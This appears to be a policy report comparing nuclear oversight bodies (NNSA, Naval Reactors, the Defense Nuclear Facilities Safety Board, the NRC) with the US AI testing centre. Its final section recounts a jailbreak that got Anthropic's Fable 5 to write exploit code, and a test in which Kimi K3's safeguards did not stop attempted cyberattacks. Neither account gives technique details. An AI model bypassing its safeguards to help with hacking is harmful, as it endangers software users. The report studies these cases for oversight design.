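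Miller's change of position is smaller than it looks. The 2014 panel had recommended independence if two years passed without significant progress, and he could fairly say the country has waited much longer. The panel's case for keeping the agency in the Department of Energy also required a Secretary who understood nuclear weapons, and a President can always choose one who does not.

Parts of the argument are weaker. Miller and Rose wrote that the independent agencies of the Cold War had warheads as their "sole mission", but the Atomic Energy Commission was also responsible for civilian nuclear power. They also said that no other nuclear-armed country runs its weapons programme this way, but did not describe how any other country runs its own.

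Their complaint about competition for money is hard to reconcile with the budget. By their own figures, defence takes up 76 percent of the department's request for fiscal year 2027. In the 2017 request it was about 63 percent. Weapons work has therefore been competing successfully from inside the department. If the remaining worry is that warheads are funded alongside civilian energy programmes, Congress could move weapons funding to the defence appropriations subcommittees, as Miller and Rose also recommend, without moving the agency. The 2014 panel considered that change but could not agree on it.

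Miller and Rose also credited the current Administrator, Brandon Williams, with starting to change the agency's culture. This suggests that a good leader can make some progress under the present structure, though they thought he would reach a limit as long as he remained under the department.

One clear benefit of independence is that it would end the duplicate reviews by department staff, which the 2014 panel documented well and nobody has seriously defended. But it would require a major reorganisation during a weapons programme that will cost more than $200 billion through 2032. The official who spoke to Jacobson in 2014 warned that splitting off the agency would be "a huge distraction", and the agency had less work to do then.

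An independent NNSA would also lose the department's inspectors, who found serious faults at Y-12 in 2008. Miller and Rose did not say who would inspect a stand-alone agency.

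## Naval Reactors, a semi-autonomous programme with a better record

Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is a part of the NNSA that already has most of the independence reformers wanted for the whole agency, and it largely inspects itself. It designs the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, supervises their construction and repair, trains the crews and disposes of the used fuel. Norman Augustine's 2014 panel called the NNSA a failed experiment, but he described this programme's performance as "world-class" in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. Because the programme belongs to the same department as the weapons plants, comparing them helps show how much of the NNSA's trouble came from semi-autonomy.

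### One director for two departments

The programme's charter is Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed on 1 February 1982. The order places one unit in the Energy Department and another in the Navy, and requires the same person to head both (Reagan Library, 1982). The Energy unit supervises the laboratories and prototype reactors, and the Navy unit supervises technical work on the fleet.

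The naval order deliberately dual-hats the programme's director, although Congress banned the practice for the NNSA Administrator's subordinates. If the laboratories and the fleet disagree about a pump, both report to the director, who decides.

The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years. The secretaries of Energy and the Navy appoint the director with the President's approval, and can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman could decide to replace Linton Brooks as NNSA Administrator in 2007 without the Navy's consent, but he would have needed the Navy Secretary's consent to remove the director of Naval Reactors early. The term probably offers little protection from a President, who can dismiss both secretaries. Two directors served the full eight years, from 1996 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2012,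 but the next left after three.

The order gave the director the modest rank of deputy assistant secretary in the Energy Department. The director reported through an assistant secretary but had direct access to the Secretary. In the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's top officer.

Congress gave the order the force of law in October 1984, according to the U.S. Code (2012), so a President cannot revoke it alone. The 1999 law made the director one of the NNSA's deputy administrators, but the order generally prevails over the rest of the NNSA's charter under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section. In December 2025 Congress moved the provision that preserves the order to the part of the code on the armed forces, as the *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) section.

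The order also makes the director responsible for each reactor from research to disposal. A director who approves a part that is cheap to make but hard to repair must deal with the repairs or leave them to a successor in the same office. The director sets and enforces the safety rules, so the programme regulates its own reactors, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

### The safety record and who keeps it

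The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reported 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024 and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). It wrote that "there has never been a reactor accident" and that no release of radioactivity had harmed human health or the environment. By August 2025 the total had passed 7,700 reactor-years across 273 reactors, according to a military press release, *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* (DVIDS).

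Radiation doses have also fallen. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) puts the total dose to workers and crews in 2025 at about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now operates 17 percent more nuclear ships. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in any year since 1979. The federal limit is 5 rem a year, and the programme adopted it 27 years before the rest of the government had to.

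The claim about accidents covers reactors, not ships. The nuclear submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion* sank in the Atlantic in 1963 and 1968. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) argues that the fuel of a sunken reactor will stay intact on the seabed.

Naval Reactors staff write these annual reports and the director approves them. The outside reviews that the reports cite are mostly old. A federal health institute examined one shipyard's radiation controls in 1983, and GAO reported favourably on the programme's Energy Department sites in 1991 after a 14-month review. The Environmental Protection Agency's latest harbour surveys date from 2005.

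Because Naval Reactors regulates itself, it also decides which radiation injury claims to count. Since 2023 it has left new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs out of its table of radiation injuries, because the Navy thinks the awards have no scientific basis. The table lists 73 awards since the programme began, but according to a footnote, the department granted 128 of the excluded claims in 2025 alone. The Navy may well be right about the science, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses behind the 2025 claims were below 1 rem.

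None of this gives much reason to doubt the central claim. A serious reactor accident would be hard to hide on ships that visit more than 150 foreign ports, and state governments' own monitoring has matched the Navy's results.

### Engineers who can give orders

Naval Reactors gives its federal officials much more control over contractors than their counterparts at Y-12 believed they had. Contractors run its laboratories and private companies build its equipment, but headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions and write the specifications. Other headquarters staff work at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to check that the work meets those specifications.

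If a worker at the Norfolk shipyard skips a step in a written procedure while handling a radioactive part, a technician who sees it must stop the work, even if the ship is late. The lapse is a "deficiency", the programme's term for anything involving radiation that someone could have done better, and managers must look at it. If it is serious enough to be an "incident", senior headquarters staff evaluate it and the director reviews it.

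The Energy Department also stations a representative at each of the six shipyards, two of which are privately owned. The representative reports to the director and has at least one assistant who audits radiation controls full time in the yard and aboard the ships. Inspectors from headquarters visit each yard, which gives some protection if the resident staff grow too close to the yard, as Sandra Finan thought had happened at Y-12.

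Over the years the programme has widened its definition of an incident to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This means senior people see minor faults before they combine into something worse. It also means that nobody can judge the programme's progress by counting incidents, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

Having more supervisors probably explains little of Naval Reactors' better record. In the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, federal staff and related costs are 3 percent of the request, compared with a little under 2 percent for the NNSA as a whole. The Navy's unit has a separate budget, so the real gap may be larger. Still, the officials' authority seems to matter more than their number. A resident inspector who finds a fault reports to someone who can order the repair and who will be held responsible if the reactor fails.

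### Advantages that have little to do with structure

Naval Reactors works on a narrow technology that changes slowly. The Navy tried a liquid-metal reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* in 1957, decided that pressurised-water reactors worked better, and has used them in every nuclear warship designed since. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships, the programme had started up 562 reactor cores of 33 designs by its 75th anniversary. Work on the reactor for the new Columbia-class submarine began in fiscal year 2010, and the first boat should go on patrol in 2031.

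The engineers also get good feedback. They can run a full-size prototype on land for years, and they examine used cores in Idaho to compare the fuel's behaviour with their predictions. The weapons laboratories, by contrast, can no longer test a complete warhead. An AI tester has a harder job still, because a model that seemed harmless may have abilities that the test failed to reveal.

Naval Reactors has one main customer, the Navy, and its director also works for the Navy. The rest of the NNSA builds warheads for a Defense Department that distrusted it in 2014, and has several other missions. Part of Naval Reactors' advantage comes from its structure, since the director's dual role puts the supplier and much of the customer's technical staff under one person.

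The programme's funding has also been fairly predictable. The department plans for its budget to grow by about 2 percent a year from 2028 to 2031. Congress may fund the programme steadily because it trusts it, in which case the predictable funding is partly a result of good performance.

The programme is also very selective. The current director, Admiral William Houston, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates (Houston 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Those who get in spend 24 weeks in a classroom and another 24 learning to operate a reactor, then must qualify again on their own ship. Officers must later pass an engineering exam that headquarters administers. Houston also said that staff tend to stay for their whole careers, but that competing for experts was getting harder.

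Many of these habits go back to Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the programme from 1948 until 1982. In 1949 he agreed with the Atomic Energy Commission that he would run both its naval reactor work and the Navy's, and he had a nuclear submarine at sea less than six years later. Reagan's order took effect as Rickover retired, and its stated purpose was to preserve the programme's "basic structure, policies, and practices". Congress attempted something harder in 1999, when it used a law to create a new organisation.

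Rickover's personal authority cannot be the whole explanation, because the record has lasted for more than 40 years without him. He may have left behind a strong culture, though, and the programme seems to favour that explanation, since one of its core principles is that "People, not organizations, get things done".

### How far the comparison goes

The programme kept its basic organisation as its parent changed from the Atomic Energy Commission to the Energy Department and then the NNSA. That is good evidence that a body can have a protected chain of command inside the Energy Department and still perform well. It also counts against Richard Mies's argument that semi-autonomy was bound to fail because no Secretary could give up control of the weapons programme.

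Mies could reply that Naval Reactors is much easier to leave alone than the warhead programme. Its budget request for 2027 is $2.39 billion, about 7 percent of the NNSA total that the Congressional Research Service reports. The Navy shares responsibility for it and would object if the Energy Department interfered. An Energy Secretary has less to gain from a fight over Naval Reactors than from one over the warheads, and would face a stronger opponent.

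The better record therefore doesn't prove that the structure was responsible. Most plausibly, the structure protected a good organisation from interference and frequent changes of leadership, but it might have protected a bad one just as well.

### Construction, cheating and cleanup

Naval Reactors has had more difficulty with construction, where the strict methods that keep its reactors safe have evidently not made costs easy to estimate. It is building a plant in Idaho to handle used fuel, and is seeking $692 million for it in 2027, up from $424 million the year before. Construction is reaching its busiest stage, so the increase is not in itself an overrun. But Houston told the Senate in April 2026 that the programme was still assessing the remaining costs and had commissioned independent reviews to check its assumptions. House members had already sought a formal assessment of the project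 in a draft of the 2026 defence bill, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

The training system has failed as well. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston had been cheating on a qualification exam for years, and expelled dozens of them. The lapse was serious because the programme relies heavily on the competence and honesty of its operators.

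Although the programme is protected from the Energy Department's orders, it has also benefited from giving up some control and using the department's skills. It faces about $7 billion in cleanup costs at its Energy Department sites, and has handed much of the work to the department's Office of Environmental Management. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) found that the partnership was on track to save billions, because the cleanup office already had experience and a national network of contractors.

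### What a new agency could copy

Congress could easily copy the fixed term and the requirement for technical experience. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term would probably not stop a President from dismissing the head of an AI testing agency, but the law could still prevent a single cabinet secretary from doing so. Eight years may be too long for such an agency. Reactor design changes slowly enough for a director's expertise to last, but someone who understood AI models well when appointed could be badly out of date by the end of the term. A shorter renewable term would keep some of the stability, though a head who wanted reappointment might try harder to please whoever grants it.

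A law could also put one official in charge of related units in two departments. This arrangement works for Naval Reactors because the Navy and the Energy Department both want reactors that run safely for decades. If one department wanted to promote AI companies and the other wanted to restrict them, the official would have to serve conflicting goals.

The rules for handling faults are probably the most useful part to copy, and an agency could adopt them wherever it sits in government. Congress could require staff to stop any test that breaks security rules and the agency's head to review every serious lapse. The NNSA could have followed both rules without a change in its legal status.

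Resident inspectors would be harder to transfer to AI oversight. The private shipyards accept them while building warships for the Navy, which can refuse to buy a ship that fails its standards. AI developers have many customers besides the government, so proposals to place examiners in their offices depend on a legal right of entry or the companies' consent.

Congress can provide the pay and job security that encourage people to stay, but it cannot create by statute a workforce that has spent whole careers on one technology. Naval Reactors had more than 30 years to build its staff before the executive order protected them.

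## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside reviewer without power to give orders

Naval Reactors writes and enforces its own safety rules and has an excellent record. The Atomic Energy Commission was less successful at policing itself, because a strict safety ruling could hold back the reactor industry it was also supposed to promote. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from commission-funded laboratories testified that they doubted the commission's rules for emergency cooling, which is supposed to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its water. Congress divided the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote reactors.

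The division did not solve the same problem at the weapons plants. The Energy Department, which later took them over, still both runs them and judges their safety. The law describes the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of these sites (quoted in Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the lack of outside oversight during the Cold War for serious harm to plant workers and nearby communities. In 1988, after a series of revelations about unsafe operations, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review the department's work from outside.

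### What the board can do

The board should have five civilian members, all respected experts in nuclear safety. The President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DNFSB Board* page. A technical staff does most of the work. It includes resident inspectors at some sites, who write weekly reports. Contractors largely report on their own performance, so the inspectors are one of the few sources of information that neither the contractors nor the department controls.

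The board covers nuclear facilities at 11 sites, seven of which belong wholly or partly to the NNSA. It oversees safety, not security, so the broken cameras at Y-12 were outside its remit. Naval Reactors and the transport of warheads are exempt.

The law gives the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The board can also require the department to send a report or give a briefing by a set date. But it cannot fine anyone, close a building or order a repair.

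The board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which it sends to the Secretary and publishes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under the process the Department of Energy (2026) describes, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, unless the board allows more time. Any rejection must be public. If the Secretary accepts any of the recommendation, the department normally has another 90 days to produce a plan and then a year to carry it out. The work usually takes longer, and the department must then explain the delay to Congress.

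### One recommendation over six years

In Recommendation 2020-1, issued in February 2020, the board found that the department's safety rules were not firm enough to ensure adequate protection for workers and the public. The department responded with a plan of 17 milestones and had completed 11 by the autumn of 2024.

The most important milestone was a new order on how each facility must analyse its hazards and choose its safety controls. Specialists from industry, the department and the board helped to draft it, and the department promised it by 27 December 2024. In May 2025, however, the department wrote that it could not estimate a date for the order or for two related standards, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress the following January. The department said it had paused work on its standards and directives to address executive orders. The board was still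 waiting for the order in July 2026.

Other recommendations have ended differently. One from 2019 concerned inadequate controls for some accident scenarios at the Pantex warhead plant. The NNSA finished the work in about five years, and the board closed the case in January 2025. The department rejected another 2019 recommendation, on the tritium plant at Savannah River, so the board asked for yearly progress reports on safety there. The department supplied one in 2025 and missed the next. The board's advice can evidently produce results when the department accepts it and keeps working on it, but the board cannot make the department finish.

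### The 2018 order and Congress's answer

In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, Defense Daily reported. The order let the department decide which requests fell within the board's jurisdiction and withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress sided with the board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) described the changes in an April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, the Secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The act also barred the board from publishing deliberative information, a rule that makes sense only if the board is entitled to see such information. The department rewrote its order in June 2020. GAO later found that the 2018 version had wrongly let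 the department decide what the board needed. At Congress's direction, the department and the board signed an agreement on access in 2022.

The same 2020 act also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). This further weakened the board because presidents and the Senate had not kept it full since before the pandemic, as the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted.

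### A board with one member

The board lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left two members. The term of the acting chair, Thomas Summers, ended that October. Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

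Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department (Exchange Monitor). The staff have kept working. After a fire in June 2026 at the Los Alamos plutonium plant, the board warned Congress that it was the fourth preventable fire since 2023 in a glove box, a sealed cabinet where workers handle plutonium. Most of the plant's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require (Horwath 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*).

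But the board can no longer issue formal recommendations. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose this power by January unless the government filled the vacant seats, and the government did not fill them. Lee can still write to the Secretary about the glove boxes, but the Secretary no longer has to publicly accept or reject her advice.

### The access dispute of 2026

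In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals of access in the previous six months. A year later the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight, and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The NNSA gave reasons for several of the refusals:

| What the board wanted | Why the NNSA refused |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety call between the NNSA and its sites | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
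| A weekly report from the Y-12 field office | It contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They were "intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| The schedule of nuclear experiments in Nevada | It went beyond the board's mission |

Several of the refusals followed a memo that James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office sent to field managers in March 2026. They wrote that field offices had complained that board staff asked for more than the law allowed. They argued that the board was only an adviser and that the department had to protect the confidentiality of the Secretary's and the President's deliberations. They pointed out that many buildings at these sites are not defence nuclear facilities, and that the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves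 from the board's functions. They told managers not to answer a questionable request until headquarters and the department's lawyers had reviewed it.

Part of this is reasonable, because the board has no reason to inspect an ordinary office block and somebody has to decide where its jurisdiction ends. However, the law lets the board decide what information it needs. The memo also left out the sentence after the weapons exclusion, which entitles the board to any weapons information necessary for its work. The department's position on drafts is the weakest, because Congress had considered the same argument in 2019 and legislated against it.

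The department can also point to the more than 3,000 documents it gave the board in fiscal year 2025 in response to 181 requests. But that year ended in September, and the board says the number of unmet requests has been growing since October.

The dispute has already stopped some safety work. The board's staff were reviewing the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a fault in one could send stray current into a warhead. The day after the memo's date, the NNSA paused its help with the review while it considered whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction. Four months later it had not given an answer.

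The board's staff tried for five months in 2025 to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. Meanwhile, NNSA leaders conditionally exempted the laboratory from the department's requirements, even though the agency's own experts, by the board's account, had found that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board still could not get full access to the Nevada site in November 2026, according to Neugeboren (2026), *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

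The public also sees less than it did. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reported that the board had stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on reviewing documents for sensitive information. This loss is serious because the board depends on publicity to get its advice followed.

### Looser safety rules

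The department was rewriting its safety rules during the same months. Marshall (2026) reported in *DOE moves to sunset ‘outdated’ regulations* that the department added expiry dates to more than 20 regulations, some of them nuclear, in May 2026. In August it announced the results of a larger effort called Project Velocity. The published counts of the changes differ. A letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gives 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, while Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) puts the total at about 58.

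Wright said the changes would remove "unnecessary barriers" and give scientists and engineers more time for their main work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) adds that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had complained about needless complexity for more than three decades, and promises to maintain rigorous safety standards. That complaint is well founded, since the Augustine-Mies panel found much the same in 2014. But it doesn't show that the department removed the right rules, and the board, which might have checked, could not get the drafts.

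In September, a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature unanimously approved letters to Wright and President Trump, warning that weaker safety requirements and obstructed oversight had created an "urgent threat" to workers, communities and national security. According to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026), the committee objected to the removal of some emergency preparedness requirements and of a process for employees to raise technical safety concerns. It noted that the department had adopted some of the discarded rules after accidents and shutdowns in New Mexico, including the 2014 radiation leak at the state's underground waste store. It asked Trump to fill the board's empty seats.

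In November, members of Congress asked the department's acting inspector general to find out who chose the changes and whether contractors drafted any of them.

### Advice or binding power

The board could do little except write to the Secretary and Congress. A regulator with binding powers could have refused to let the Nevada laboratory operate until the NNSA answered its questions about fire, and could have penalised a site that withheld records.

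There is still a good case for an advisory board. The Augustine-Mies panel thought the NNSA suffered from too many people who could block work without being held responsible for delays, and a regulator would add another. With an advisory board, the Secretary makes the decision and remains responsible for the result. The arrangement was also workable for most of three decades, when, by the board's account, the department cooperated fully.

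The board's weakness is that the department can stop cooperating when under pressure to produce more, which is when outside review is most useful. The board noted that the refusals came during a considerable increase in production.

Congress could reduce this weakness without creating a regulator. It could let members serve until their successors arrive, or allow a short-handed board to issue recommendations. It could also give a court, rather than the agency under review, the final decision in disputes over access. These rules would also suit a board that reviewed a classified AI testing programme, because that board would depend just as heavily on access.

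### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost some of its independence

The NRC has binding powers that the board lacks, such as refusing a licence, and some people want to model an AI commission on it. But President Trump narrowed its independence in 2025 without changing the law that created it. In February he ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

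According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the May order directs the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which comes close to the promotional job that Congress separated from licensing in 1974. The rewrite covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from lawmakers that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted. Patteson (2026) reported in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* that a bill in Congress would also scale down a committee that independently reviews new reactors.

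Ho Nieh, the commission's chair, defends its autonomy. In June he said that "independence does not mean isolation" and argued that regulators must license reactors faster to meet rising demand for electricity (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He may be right about the speed, but the President has set the commission's deadlines and much of its agenda, and since the *Slaughter* ruling can probably dismiss commissioners who resist.

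The NRC's formal procedures still have some value, as its handling of one radiation rule shows. Plants have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Rowe (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* that the commission proposed dropping that requirement in July 2026 and said the public would still have adequate protection. Because the commission published the proposal, workers and members of Congress could object before it took effect. The safety board had asked to see an Energy Department memo about dropping the same principle from the department's own rules by 6 January 2026, and six months later it still had no copy.

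## The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and its loss of independence in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing office, has no law of its own, whereas even the weak nuclear safety board is legally entitled to see the Energy Department's records. The Commerce Department renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. That year officials replaced its director within days of choosing him, told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and asked its staff to report informally to the White House, all without needing Congress's agreement.

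### An expert office without a statute

The department founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it CAISI and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

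The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. The centre has none of the NNSA's legal protection from other officials' orders.

The centre's main job is to test commercial AI models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The tests are unclassified, and developers take part under voluntary agreements. It also leads a taskforce of experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

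NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also lists among the centre's duties serving as the industry's main point of contact in the government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The centre therefore advocates for companies whose products it tests. This conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the centre cannot approve or forbid anything.

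A company can refuse to let the centre test a model. If it agrees, neither the company nor any federal agency has to act on the results, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out. The centre's influence therefore depends on whether people in power choose to listen and whether it can publish its findings.

The centre's staff is small but has a strong reputation in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That is about a tenth of what Y-12 had planned to spend on security alone in 2012.

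### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

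The department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and people familiar with the matter said Burns was still going through onboarding at the time. On either account, somebody overruled the original choice before Burns could show whether he was good at the job.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was a qualified scientist and manager, so the change did not obviously lower the standard of leadership. But staff learned from it that someone could lose the top post because of a past employer, in a field where most experts have worked for one of a handful of companies.

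The centre's position seemed to be strengthening in early May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department had announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to let the government test their models. Later that month the department removed its description of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer, though the testing continued.

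Officials were meanwhile "sharply split" between the Commerce Department and the national security staff over who should handle AI security, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post*.

### The halt on published assessments

The national security side gained an important advantage on 2 June, when Trump signed an order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to measure models' hacking abilities in secret. About a week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works for the White House, not the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*,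 which summarises the *Journal*'s report, adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

The stated worry was that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This worry has some merit, because a would-be attacker can learn from a score alone which model to try.

But the centre kept publishing about Chinese models. One assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released a week after the *Journal*'s story. In July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which disclosed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. Kimi K3's developer was about to let anyone download its weights. If the main fear was helping attackers, this report would have been a strong candidate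 for secrecy. The halt seems to have applied mostly to findings about American companies' models, though officials never published its terms.

Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, both of which Trump's AI plan had told the centre to study.

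### The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, to find weaknesses in their own software. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected.

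Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

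The next day, Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, a source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreigner in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

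Lutnick signed the letter but was probably not the main person behind it. A group of officials agreed on the ban and Trump approved it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Transformer describes a contest for influence involving Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, in which Lutnick was apparently less important.

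Other departments did not review the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review for a letter telling a company it needs a licence. But an application for that licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global 2026).

### What the government thought was dangerous

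Officials gave several reasons for the ban, mostly anonymously. The main one was the jailbreak. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking ability of the stronger version. They also accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call had contained a demand to withdraw Fable but no details of the problem.

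*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another reason for the limits. According to a person familiar with the matter, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody at the White House had raised this with the company.

The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic 2026) reports that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it, told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known flaws and ones they had planted. This suggests that the Amazon report showed a gap in the safeguards but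 no new danger from it. But officials may have had other evidence, and a gap that seems harmless at first can lead to a worse one.

The two sides settled in stages. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

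It is unclear whether the ban was legal. Export law was written for things that leave the country, but a foreigner who uses Fable sends questions to a model that stays on its servers. Rasser reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

### The part the centre's own tests played

Fall's office seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and he reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the ban, so the centre apparently did more to help end the dispute than to start it.

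Kessler made the centre sound more important. He told the House committee that the ban "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether Kessler's bureau had done that evaluation, he replied that assessing models was the centre's job.

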